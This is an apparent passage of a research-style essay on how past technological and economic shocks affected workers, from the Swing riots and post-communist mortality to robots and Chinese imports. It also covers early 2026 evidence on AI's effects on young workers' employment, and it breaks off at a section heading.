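Threshing machines took work from some farm labourers, as spinning machines had from their wives. Threshing, which separates grain from husks, had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one ten times. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began breaking the machines, and the unrest, named after a fictitious "Captain Swing", grew to more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. The army put the movement down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

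Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused the riots or merely provided a target. They searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned the machines, added reports from agricultural surveys, and mapped the results onto 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6 percent of parishes without a known machine and 26.1 percent of parishes with one.

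Farmers who feared a riot may have avoided buying a machine, which would hide part of the effect. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by the share of heavy clay in their soil, which did not depend on the risk of riots. That share helps to predict how much wheat farmers grew, and wheat was the only crop that early machines could thresh at a profit. Parishes with more clay had fewer machines and fewer riots, even after allowing for how well the land suited cereals in general. The comparison implies about six extra riots for every recorded machine, against 0.4 in the simple comparison. The direction of this effect is more believable than its size, since the average parish had only 0.3 riots. The high estimate probably reflects the many machines that nobody advertised, and wheat districts may also have been restless for other reasons.

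Bad weather, a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium also contributed to the unrest of 1830. Machines led to more unrest where landowners had enclosed the common land on which poor families had kept animals and gathered fuel, and there was less unrest near manufacturing towns, where labourers could look for other work. Winter unemployment was 7.6 percent where machines had spread and 5.5 percent elsewhere, while summer unemployment hardly differed. The winter gap was not large, but it seems to have been enough to contribute to unrest in villages where people had already lost other ways of getting through the winter, in some cases including spinning.

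### Health in factory towns and on early farms

Manheim's strongest evidence on industrialisation concerns health, though he overstates part of it. He writes that over a third of the British population worked in factories in 1840. But textiles, metals and machine-making together accounted for only 13.4 percent of jobs in 1851, according to figures Crafts cites, and many people in those industries did not work in factories. English life expectancy at birth rose from the mid-thirties in the 1780s to about 40 in the 1820s, then stayed there for roughly half a century, so mortality did not shoot up across the country.

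Conditions in the big industrial towns were much worse than that average. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney (1998), in *Urbanization, Mortality, and the Standard of Living Debate*, estimate that life expectancy in the largest provincial cities fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to 29 in the 1830s, and took decades to recover. Small children died in especially large numbers, from infections that spread through crowded housing and dirty water. Speed clearly mattered here, because towns grew faster than anyone built sewers for them. The shortage of capital that Allen describes helps explain why builders put up the towns so cheaply. The necessary engineering already existed, but too few towns paid for it until the later nineteenth century.

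Adult height is a rough measure of childhood nutrition and illness. *Height, Health and History*, by Roderick Floud, Kenneth Wachter and Annabel Gregory (1990), used British military records and found that men born in the second quarter of the nineteenth century grew up shorter than those born just before them. *Sample-Selection Biases and the Industrialization Puzzle*, by Howard Bodenhorn, Timothy Guinnane and Thomas Mroz (2017), questions such findings. Britain's soldiers were volunteers, and when civilian jobs paid better, taller and healthier men may have stayed out of the army. The recruits would then get shorter even if the population did not. The evidence from deaths in the towns is less open to this objection.

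Skeletons are almost the only evidence about the first farmers. At many sites, people who took up farming had more defects in their tooth enamel, more signs of anaemia and infection, and shorter bodies than the foragers before them. Migration complicates the comparison, since farmers who moved into a region may have had different genes for height. Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues (2022) accounted for this by combining skeletal measurements with ancient DNA from 167 Europeans. They found that people of the Neolithic, the period when farming spread, were 3.8 centimetres shorter than their genes would predict, relative to earlier Europeans. But a lesion on a bone also shows that the person survived an illness long enough for the bone to react, so a population with more lesions is not always a sicker one. Farming populations also grew, so many people lived who otherwise would not have. The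 evidence favours Manheim on health, but the word "transition" fits poorly because the change lasted hundreds of generations, and few of the people in them could have known that life had ever been different.

### The end of communism

Between 1989 and 1992, governments across eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union freed prices, stopped directing production and began selling state firms. These changes reached almost everyone within a few years, which makes them closer in speed to what people fear from AI than anything in British industrialisation, though they involved no new technology.

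Russia's measured output fell by about 40 percent between 1990 and 1998, and Ukraine's fell by more. The official figures exaggerate the loss, because some Soviet production was of goods nobody wanted and statisticians missed much of the new private economy. Even so, it was a depression on the scale of the 1930s. Male life expectancy in Russia fell from 63.8 years in 1990 to 57.7 in 1994, and female life expectancy from 74.4 to 71.2. The extra deaths were mostly among working-age adults, from heart disease, alcohol, accidents and violence. Poland had a shorter recession, and by the mid-1990s its output exceeded its 1989 level.

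In *Mass Privatisation and the Post-Communist Mortality Crisis* (2009), David Stuckler, Lawrence King and Martin McKee blamed fast privatisation for a rise in deaths among working-age men. They followed death rates from 1989 to 2002 and defined mass privatisation as moving at least a quarter of large state firms into private hands within two years. It was associated with a 12.8 percent rise in male mortality and a much larger rise in male unemployment. The link with mortality was weak or absent in countries where many people belonged to a church, union, club or other organisation, which would explain why the Czech Republic could privatise quickly without a jump in deaths.

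In *Did Post-Communist Privatization Increase Mortality?*, John Earle and Scott Gehlbach (2011) reworked the data and found that the link between mass privatisation and mortality did not hold up when they recalculated the measure of privatisation, allowed a short delay before a policy could affect deaths, or accounted for each country's own trend in mortality. They also found no sign that Russian regions that privatised more had more deaths in the early 1990s.

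Comparing whole countries may be too crude, since they differed in so many ways. Aytalina Azarova and colleagues (2017) instead compared Russian towns that depended on a single industry, interviewing residents about relatives who had lived through the 1990s. Mortality among working-age men was 13 percent higher in towns where privatisation was fast than in towns where it was slow, after adjusting for drinking, smoking and other differences. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 26 percent, so the study supports Stuckler and his colleagues but is not conclusive.

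Alcohol accounts for many of the Russian deaths. Mikhail Gorbachev's campaign against drinking, from 1985 to 1988, had cut consumption and saved many lives. In *The Gorbachev Anti-Alcohol Campaign and Russia's Mortality Crisis*, Jay Bhattacharya, Christina Gathmann and Grant Miller (2013) argue that the end of the campaign explains a large share of the later deaths, some of which the campaign had only postponed. The size of the fall in life expectancy therefore depends on the starting year. Male life expectancy was about 62 in 1984, before the campaign, so measured from that year it had fallen by roughly four years by 1994, rather than six.

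Alcohol and economic collapse are compatible explanations, though. Cheap vodka did more damage to men who had lost their jobs or whose employers had stopped paying them, and the Russian state had become too weak to tax and control its sale. The speed of reform alone doesn't distinguish the countries that suffered most from the rest. Poland freed most prices almost overnight but took years to sell its large firms. Belarus hardly privatised at all, but male life expectancy there still fell by about four years during the 1990s. Fast privatisation may well have made things worse in some Russian towns, but the state's ability to pay pensions, collect taxes and enforce contracts seems to have mattered more than the pace of reform.

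### How much can a few cases tell us?

Manheim offers odds of two to one that, if superintelligence has led to a reasonably good future by 2040, people will widely agree that there was a period when AI was clearly doing more harm than good. He admits that he has very few historical cases to go on. To widen the sample, he asked ChatGPT for the five largest technological transformations. It listed farming, writing, ironworking, fossil fuels and, as a single item, electricity, computing and telecommunications. It described benefits when he asked neutrally about their near-term effects. He then asked whether there was a plausible case that each had harmed most of the people first affected, and it gave one. He acknowledges that this question was leading, and the list adds little to the two cases he started with.

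He also suggests that the bad period gets shorter each time, from about ten thousand years for farming to about a century for industry, and perhaps far less for AI. Two past cases are too few to establish a trend. A century is also too long an estimate for industry, since average wages were rising in line with output within about seventy years of the first spinning mills, and sooner on Clark's figures.

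In a 2023 paper, Schneider and Hillary Vipond argue that the first industrial revolution may be the only precedent for the changes now beginning, because nothing else was on the same scale. Crafts thinks it is a bad precedent for rapid technological change, because productivity grew slowly in Britain before 1830 and steam power did not have its greatest effect until nearly a century after James Watt's patent. Both can be right, because the British case shows what happens to people when a machine takes over their trade, but not what happens when machines take over many trades within a few years. The post-communist countries changed quickly, but machines did not drive the change, and there was no growing output from which to compensate the losers. There is better data on smaller shocks, such as Colombia's trade reform or the automation of twentieth-century factories, but these did not affect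 most workers' jobs.

Electrification went much better. Electric motors supplied about 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and nearly 80 percent thirty years later. The share of homes with electricity rose from 8 percent in 1907 to 68 percent in 1930, though only about a tenth of farms had it by then. Some workers lost out. Rowena Gray (2013) found in *Taking Technology to Task* that electrification reduced demand for mid-paid jobs that relied on manual skill, relative to jobs that paid more or less. But workers suffered nothing like what the handloom weavers had, and real wages grew strongly.

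Manheim regards electrification as a far smaller revolution than industrialisation, at least if computing is excluded. Allen's history suggests another reason why electrification did less harm. British inventors between 1770 and 1840 mostly found cheaper ways to make things that people already made by hand, so each success took customers from an existing trade. From the late nineteenth century, inventors also produced many new goods, many of them electrical, and factories needed ever more workers to make them. The same general-purpose AI system may well do both, taking over a clerk's existing work for less money, like the power loom, and making possible a treatment nobody could offer before, like the electric light.

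## What happens to workers and towns when their jobs disappear?

Nobody recorded what most British spinners and weavers earned after machines replaced them, so historians have to infer what happened to them from parish reports and average wages. For job losses since the 1970s, economists can use payroll and tax records to follow the same people for decades. These more recent shocks were smaller than the industrial revolution, but the records show which workers recovered.

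### Earnings after a mass layoff

*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) set the pattern for this research. It used payroll records for 5 percent of Pennsylvania's workers from 1974 to 1986, and looked at people who had spent at least six years with one employer. The records did not show whether people had resigned or lost their jobs, so the study concentrated on workers who left firms that had shrunk by more than 30 percent. It compared their earnings with those of similar people who kept their jobs.

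Six years after leaving, the displaced workers still earned 25 percent less than they otherwise would have, and their earnings had recovered little since the third year. Their earnings had begun to fall three years before they left, partly because struggling firms put people on temporary layoff. Comparing their pay in the year before they left with their pay afterwards would therefore miss nearly half of the loss.

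Factory workers who moved to another factory in the same narrow industry still lost 20 percent of their earnings, and those who left manufacturing lost 38 percent. Jacobson and colleagues conclude that much of the loss comes from something tied to the old employer, though they could not identify it. Coworkers who kept their jobs at the shrinking firms also fell behind, but by much less.

Pennsylvania's job market was poor in the early 1980s, especially around Pittsburgh, but displaced workers' average earnings losses would have been only about 30 percent smaller if the whole state had been doing as well as Philadelphia. In Washington State, workers who lost their jobs during the Great Recession earned 16 percent less than a stable comparison group five years later. These figures cover only long-tenured workers, who are a minority of those laid off. Minimum-wage workers lose little in the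 long run because their next job usually pays about the same.

How much laid-off workers lose depends heavily on the state of the economy. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, followed American men who lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs. The men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings if national unemployment was below 6 percent at the time, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent. Firms that lay people off in a recession may differ from those that do so in a boom, but the large gap fits the idea that job loss does more damage when many other people are looking for work.

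### Deaths after job loss

Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, matched the Pennsylvania records to US deaths up to 2006. Among men who had held their jobs for years, the death rate in the year after displacement was 50 to 100 percent higher than expected. Twenty years later it was still 10 to 15 percent higher. If that increase lasted for life, a man displaced at 40 would lose 1 to 1.5 years of life expectancy. There was little or no effect on men displaced close to retirement.

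Few middle-aged men die in any one year, so even doubling their death rate adds a small number of deaths. If 3 in 1,000 would normally die in a year, job loss would add between 1.5 and 3 deaths per 1,000 in the first year.

Sullivan and von Wachter found that mortality rose with the size of a firm's job cuts. They compared whole workforces, including the people who stayed, at firms that shrank and firms that did not, so selective layoffs of the least healthy workers could not explain the increase. Lower long-run earnings could account for 50 to 75 percent of the lasting increase in mortality, and less stable earnings for another 20 to 25 percent.

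Researchers found extra deaths after job loss in Norway and Sweden but not in Finland. Sullivan and von Wachter point out that the European studies covered shorter periods, and that European workers often have universal health insurance and tend to lose less income.

The timing of a job loss seems to affect deaths as well as earnings. *Recessions, job loss, and mortality among older US adults* (Noelke and Beckfield, 2014) followed Americans who had jobs at ages 45 to 66. Those who lost their job in a recession had a 60 percent higher risk of death, with an uncertainty range of 10 to 130 percent. Those who lost their job in normal times or a boom had no higher risk.

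A country's death rate tends to fall during recessions. Most people keep their jobs, and some may have more time to look after themselves. The rate can therefore fall even while people who lost their jobs are dying sooner.

### When the old job changes

Researchers can rarely trace layoffs to a particular machine. In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, Braxton and Taska (2023) studied whether technology makes it harder to recover from a layoff, whatever its cause. They counted how often online job ads in each occupation asked for computer or software skills in 2007 and in 2017, and compared the change with the earnings of people who had lost jobs in that occupation. They estimate that technological change accounts for 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss.

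This does not mean that technology caused 45 percent of the layoffs. For example, a draughtsman might lose his job because his employer goes bankrupt, and then find that every other firm wants someone who knows the latest design software. He takes a lower-paid job that still uses his old skills. In the Stone Centre interview *Technological change and the consequences of job loss*, Braxton and Taska say that their results come largely from people who had to change occupation in this way.

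An occupation can look healthy in employment statistics while people who lose their jobs in it cannot get back in. Braxton and Taska found that the occupations with the fastest-growing software requirements neither shrank nor grew on average, and that their average pay rose faster than elsewhere. These occupations mostly involved mental work, and they employed more graduates and more older people than others did.

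Technology can also reduce the earnings of people who never lose their jobs. *Where Have the Middle-Wage Workers Gone?* (Guido Matias Cortes, 2016) used a long-running American survey to follow people in routine jobs, which are the easiest to automate. Lehr and Restrepo, who fitted their model of gradual automation to his results, report that people in such jobs in 1985 earned 16 percent less by 2007 than similar workers in other occupations. Those who stayed in routine work had the slowest wage growth. Those who left for manual service jobs took a pay cut at first, but over ten years their wages grew faster than the wages of those who stayed. Many people seem to have stayed too long in a declining trade, as the handloom weavers did.

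Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, compared the text of patents with descriptions of what workers do, and found that labour-saving technologies reduced the earnings of people whose tasks they replaced, in offices as well as factories and at all ages. Sarah Bana found that people displaced from shrinking occupations stay out of work longer, and earn less when they find a job, than people displaced from other occupations in the same state and year.

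Losing a job to technology may be only modestly worse than losing one for other reasons. The CHRO Association's *When tech replaces jobs the fallout can lasts years* reports that Goldman Sachs economists found these workers take a pay cut only a little over 3 percent larger than other displaced workers do, although their earnings also grow more slowly for a decade. Most of the harm seems to come from losing a long-held job, whatever the cause.

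### Telephone operators

In the early twentieth century, operating a telephone switchboard was among the most common jobs for American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in over half of the national network, eliminating most of these jobs. AT&T converted different cities in different years, so Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, could compare cities that had just switched with cities that had not. They also linked census records to follow individual women over time.

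Ten years later, women who had been operators when their city switched were more likely than other operators to be in lower-paying occupations or out of work. But young women who reached working age after the switch were as likely to have a job as before. They went into office work and lower-skilled service jobs instead, including some new kinds of work.

Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, add that inventors had developed mechanical switching in the 1880s, and that AT&T took nearly a century to replace its operators. Nationally, this was about as gradual as automation gets. But an operator whose city switched in 1925 gained little from other cities switching decades later. She would have needed a gradual change at her own exchange. The slow national pace may have helped younger women more, by giving other office work time to grow.

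Most operators were young, and many would have left within a few years anyway. That made losing the job easier than losing a trade people expect to practise for life, but the women employed at the time were still left worse off.

### Industrial robots in America and Germany

In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo studied industrial robots in the United States between 1990 and 2007. They divided the country into 722 commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work, and estimated each zone's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and how fast those industries were adopting robots in Europe. One more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people with a job by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77 percent, relative to a zone with no robots.

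*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Wolfgang Dauth and three colleagues, 2021) found that robots had no effect on total employment in Germany between 1994 and 2014, although Germany had far more robots per worker than the United States. Each robot eliminated about two manufacturing jobs, but the same areas gained a similar number of jobs in business services. Robots did not make factory workers more likely to be laid off, and most stayed with their employer, often in a different occupation. The manufacturing jobs disappeared because factories hired fewer young people.

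German workers have more say in how a company makes cuts, through unions and elected works councils, and German firms invest heavily in training. Both give employers a reason to move people to other work rather than dismiss them. Germany also exported many more cars and machines during these years, so its factories had other work to offer. The two studies show that the damage from a machine depends heavily on where a firm installs it, but they do not show which of these factors mattered most.

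The difference extends to health. *Death by Robots?* (Rourke O'Brien, Elizabeth Bair and Atheendar Venkataramani, 2022) found that one more robot per thousand workers in an American area led to about 8 more deaths a year per 100,000 men aged 45 to 54, and about 4 more per 100,000 women of that age. Drug overdoses and suicides accounted for part of the increase. *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Rania Gihleb and colleagues, 2022) found that robots reduced workplace injuries in the United States but also led to more deaths from drugs and alcohol and more mental health problems. In Germany, robots made jobs less physically demanding and disability less common, and had no clear effect on mental health.

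### Competition from Chinese imports

China's exports grew quickly in the 1990s, and faster after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson attributed about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese competition. They showed that most of the workers who lost their jobs did not move to other industries or other towns, although many economists had expected them to.

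*Trade Adjustment* (Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Song, 2014) followed individual workers from 1992 to 2007. Over that period, the average worker in an industry exposed to Chinese imports lost a total of about half a year's pay compared with workers in other industries. That average includes people who never lost their jobs.

The latest follow-up, *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), shows that places and workers fared very differently. It uses census and payroll records to track commuting zones and individual workers from 2000 to 2019. It measures a zone's exposure by combining the growth of Chinese imports in each industry with that industry's share of local jobs. Because imports may also have grown due to rising American demand, it uses China's exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the part that came from China's own growth.

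The table shows the effect of being one standard deviation more exposed, roughly the gap between an average zone and a badly hit one.

| Change since 2000, relative to less exposed zones | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs, per 100 working-age residents in 2000 | −0.84 | −1.38 |
| Other jobs, per 100 working-age residents in 2000 | +0.52 | +3.49 |
| All jobs, per 100 working-age residents in 2000 | −0.32 | +2.11 |
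| Percentage of working-age residents with a job | −1.36 | −0.98 |

Manufacturing jobs in the exposed zones never came back, and the loss by 2019 amounted to about one in seven. But after 2010, hospitals, schools, shops and restaurants hired so many people that these zones had more jobs overall than they would have had without the exposure. Their populations grew even faster, so the percentage of residents with a job stayed lower, although the 2019 estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect on that percentage could be zero.

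The new jobs mostly went to people other than those who had lost theirs. College graduates accounted for more than 95 percent of the net gain in employment, and women for about three-quarters. Many of the new workers had been children in 2000 or were immigrants in their first American job. US-born White and Black Americans without college degrees bore almost all the net losses.

People who worked in manufacturing in 2000 were less likely to have a job ten years later, though most of that gap had closed by 2019. More of them had moved to other work in the same area, often in industries that paid less. They were also less likely than similar workers elsewhere to have taken a job in another area. Autor and colleagues suggest that falling house prices may have given people a reason to stay, and that pensions and public health insurance for older residents helped pay for the new jobs in health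 care, but they have not tested either idea.

The harm spread beyond factory workers. Exposed areas collected less tax and cut public services, and more of their children grew up in poverty or with a single parent. In 2000 Congress removed the threat of a sudden rise in tariffs on Chinese goods. Justin Pierce and Peter Schott (2020) found in *Trade Liberalization and Mortality* that counties with many jobs in the industries most affected went on to have more fatal drug overdoses, specifically among white people. A county at the 75th percentile of exposure had roughly 2 to 3 more overdose deaths a year per 100,000 people than one at the 25th.

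The opioid epidemic was spreading at the same time, so the supply of opioids could explain some of these deaths. Pierce and Schott controlled for state opioid laws and found much the same result. But Christopher Ruhm (2019), in *Drivers of the Fatal Drug Epidemic*, estimates that economic decline explains less than a tenth of the total rise in American drug deaths, and attributes the rise mainly to the drugs' availability and growing danger. The two findings are compatible if job losses made some counties more vulnerable to an epidemic that would have happened anyway.

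### Effects on voting

In *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi found that areas more exposed to Chinese imports moved towards the Republicans in presidential elections between 2000 and 2016. In congressional elections, exposed districts with a white majority became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, and exposed districts without one became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. The researchers calculated that if Chinese imports had grown half as fast, Donald Trump would have lost Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and so the 2016 election. Trump won those states so narrowly that many other things could have changed the result.

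The effect of factory job losses on voting varies. Yi Che and colleagues (2022), in *Did Trade Liberalization with China Influence US Elections?*, found that counties exposed to competition from Chinese imports at first shifted towards the Democrats, who at the time were more likely than Republicans to vote for limits on trade. This shift faded after 2010. Voters may have favoured whichever party promised protection from imports.

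In *Global Competition and Brexit* (2018), Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found that British regions facing more competition from Chinese imports voted more heavily to leave the European Union. Residents who did not work in manufacturing responded much as factory workers did. With Massimo Anelli, they reported in 2021 that people in western Europe whose jobs were more vulnerable to robots were more likely to support the radical right. A shock to a small part of the workforce can therefore affect policy for everyone, because people vote on what is happening around them as well as on their own pay.

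### Why some countries lost less

The United States and Britain bought much more from China without selling it much more in return, and both lost many manufacturing jobs. Germany and Switzerland lost fewer because their exports to China grew strongly. In Japan, areas whose industries faced large increases in Chinese imports gained jobs, because many of those imports were cheap parts for Japanese factories. *The Rise of the East and the Far East* (Dauth and two colleagues, 2014) estimates that trade with China and eastern Europe left Germany with about 440,000 more jobs than it would otherwise have had.

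The effects of losing a job also differ between countries. Antoine Bertheau and colleagues applied the same method to seven European countries in *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* (2023). Displaced workers' earnings fell about three times as much in Italy, Spain and Portugal as in Denmark and Sweden, mainly because workers in the southern countries were less likely to find another job.

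The trade results suggest that AI's effect on a country's jobs will depend heavily on whether the country sells the technology and the things it makes possible, or only buys them. A country whose firms use AI to win foreign customers could gain jobs in the same industries that lose them elsewhere.

### Relative losses and national gains

Most of these regional studies measure how exposed places did compared with other places. They do not directly measure what happened to the country.

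Suppose a tenth of the population lives in towns exposed to a shock. The shock reduces the share of people with jobs by 3 percentage points in those towns and raises it by 1 point everywhere else. The gap between the two changes is 4 points, and national employment rises by 0.6 points. Suppose instead that the shock reduces employment by 5 points in the towns and by 1 point elsewhere. The gap is still 4 points, but national employment falls by 1.4 points. A regional comparison gives the same answer in both cases because it measures only the gap.

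Estimating national job losses from differences between regions requires extra assumptions. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that each robot eliminated about six jobs in its own area but only 3.3 in the country as a whole, because other areas benefited from cheaper goods. *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2016) estimates that Chinese imports eliminated 2 to 2.4 million American jobs between 1999 and 2011. That total excludes any jobs that cheaper imports may have created nationwide.

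The same problem arises with companies. Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, found that French manufacturers that adopted robots added jobs, but their competitors lost more jobs than the adopters added. Someone who looked only at the adopters would wrongly conclude that robots create jobs overall.

Trade with China benefited the United States overall. *What Are the Price Effects of Trade?* (Jaravel and Sager, 2019) estimates that lower prices were worth about $400,000 to American consumers for every job lost. *Trade and Labor Market Dynamics* (Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro, 2019) estimates that the trade raised US welfare by about 0.2 percent. *Slicing the Pie* (Galle, Rodríguez-Clare and Yi, 2023) also finds an average gain, but the worst-hit groups of workers lost up to five times as much as the average person gained.

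Models like these depend on assumptions about how easily people move to other places and industries. Autor and colleagues found little movement of either kind among the workers they tracked, so the models may understate how much some people lost. That alone would not turn the national gain into a loss, since more than 300 million people shared the benefit to consumers.

### Jobs in the rest of the economy

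Each of these shocks left most of the economy unaffected. Manufacturing provided about 14 percent of private payroll jobs in the United States in 2000, and only part of it faced serious competition from China. Young women who could no longer become telephone operators took office jobs, and young Germans who could no longer get factory jobs went into business services. In each case the next generation did reasonably well because it could choose an occupation that the shock had not reached. Transformative AI might leave few such occupations, or it might create new ones quickly, and none of these cases can show which will happen.

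The recovery of American manufacturing towns may also have depended on money from elsewhere. If public pensions and health insurance paid for many of the new jobs, the money came largely from taxpayers whose own jobs were secure. A shock to most occupations at once would leave fewer such taxpayers, though much larger output would make it easier to support people if governments could tax it.

Economists would also find it harder to measure the damage. Every estimate here compares people or places hit by a shock with others it mostly missed. If AI affected nearly everyone within a few years, there would be no such comparison group, and a loss common to all regions would not show up in a regional study.

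The American zones exposed to Chinese imports took more than ten years to regain the jobs they had lost, even though the surge in imports slowed sharply after 2007. AI might not slow down in the same way. If it kept changing which jobs were available every few years, towns would still be recovering from one round of losses when the next began.

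## How much disruption has AI caused so far, and how much is expected?

AI has not yet caused mass unemployment. In September 2026, nearly four years after ChatGPT came out, American unemployment was 4.2 percent (EconoTimes, *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers*, 2026), which is low by historical standards. But employers seem to be hiring fewer young people for work that AI does well, and economists disagree about how much of this decline AI has caused.

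Most studies of the question rank occupations by their "exposure" to AI. Researchers split each job into tasks, rate whether AI could do or speed up each task, and combine the ratings into a score. In *AI & Jobs*, the campaign group TechEquity reviewed 28 widely cited publications and objected that the ratings often come from an AI model, and that employers do not always replace a worker whose tasks a machine can do. Both points are fair, though random errors in the scores would usually make the differences between occupations look smaller than they are. A more serious problem is that exposed jobs are mostly office jobs, many of them held by graduates, so anything else that hurts such jobs can look like an effect of AI.

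### Unemployment

The newest evidence is *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a November commentary from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland. It finds that since late 2022, American unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, especially among young workers. People in the exposed occupations are not losing their jobs any faster, but those who are out of work take longer to find another.

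Hiring has also slowed for workers less exposed to AI. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) calculate in *Aggregate or Structural?* that these workers account for about half of the fall in the American job-finding rate since mid-2023. They call AI exposure an important factor but not the dominant one.

The Budget Lab at Yale University, which began studying this in 2025, found no clear effect of AI on jobs in its 14 October analysis. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the lab's measures of AI use had no connection with employment or unemployment, and that changes in the mix of occupations did not clearly follow AI's spread. The lab's researchers explained in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of people working in the most vulnerable occupations should shrink.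 They found that the pace of change was only slightly faster than in the years after office computers and the internet arrived. However, this approach tests the whole workforce, so it can miss a large effect on a small group.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the US government's monthly household survey for June to August 2026, when a new class of graduates was entering the job market. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 was not unusually high compared with the previous four summers. It also did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. The rate was nearly two percentage points higher when it included graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

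The survey includes few people in such a narrow group, so it could miss a moderate rise. It also counts a graduate working in a café as employed, and the study leaves out anyone still at university.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds a much larger effect using records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. The August 2026 version follows a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and rose 10 percent in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. A year earlier the shortfall was 15 percent. Older workers show no comparable gap.

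The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people; dismissals did not rise. German factories responded to robots in much the same way, but young Germans made up the loss in other work, while young Americans have only partly done so. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms fell about 2 percent, while employment in every older age group grew.

Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people mostly ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do tasks for them, and did not fall in the same way where people mostly use it to help them do tasks themselves. This is some of the best evidence that AI contributed to the decline, because a general slump in office hiring would not obviously follow that pattern.

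Other differences between occupations could still explain part of the gap. The table shows how employment of 22- to 25-year-olds changed in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth, after allowing for some of those differences.

| Allowing for | Firms followed since 2018 (percentage points) | Firms followed since 2021 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 | −19.3 |
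| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Controlling for education removes at least half of the effect, and what remains is uncertain enough that it could be zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer two possible explanations. AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case controlling for education hides part of AI's effect. Or something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. The payroll data are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

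The timing also makes it less clear that AI caused the fall in employment. Iscenko and Millet (2026) point out that job advertisements in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT was released, and then fell sharply. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates that March. If firms stop replacing people who leave, employment falls some months after job advertisements do, even if AI has no effect.

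The payroll records confirm that jobs exposed to AI boomed during the pandemic and then fell back. By November 2022 they had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to other jobs. If this had been only a return to normal, the decline should have ended then, but it continued for more than three years, including a period when interest rates were falling. Higher interest rates may well have started the slump in hiring, but they poorly explain why it lasted so long.

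*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) reaches a similar result using US government employment records instead of data from one payroll company's customers. It compares industries within states. Employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the fifth of these industry groups most exposed to AI fell 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared, but stayed stable in less exposed industries. Interest rates might account for up to a quarter of the relative decline through mid-2025. The records classify people by industry, so a law firm's receptionist counts the same as its lawyers. Some of the trends also seem to have begun with the pandemic.

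The 19 percent figure probably overstates the national effect. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 percentage points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in a large Census Bureau survey. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial firms and differ mainly on education, health care and government. The Census Bureau changed how it estimates the population during those years, which explains some of the difference, and some jobs may have moved to firms that do not use ADP.

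### Danish workplaces

Exposure scores measure what AI could do in a job, not whether workers use it. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024 about their use of AI chatbots. The workers came from 7,000 workplaces and 11 exposed occupations, such as accounting, teaching and software development. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024, then compared chatbot users with non-users in similar jobs.

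Chatbot use had no measurable effect on average earnings or hours, and the estimates rule out effects larger than 2 percent. Most users who saved time spent it on other tasks. A few moved into better-paid occupations, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'.

Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not. This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the decline. However, the comparison would miss any effect that was equal at both kinds of workplace, such as managers everywhere putting off hiring because they expected AI to improve. The data also end in 2024, when chatbots could do much less than the AI systems of 2026.

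### Why the studies disagree

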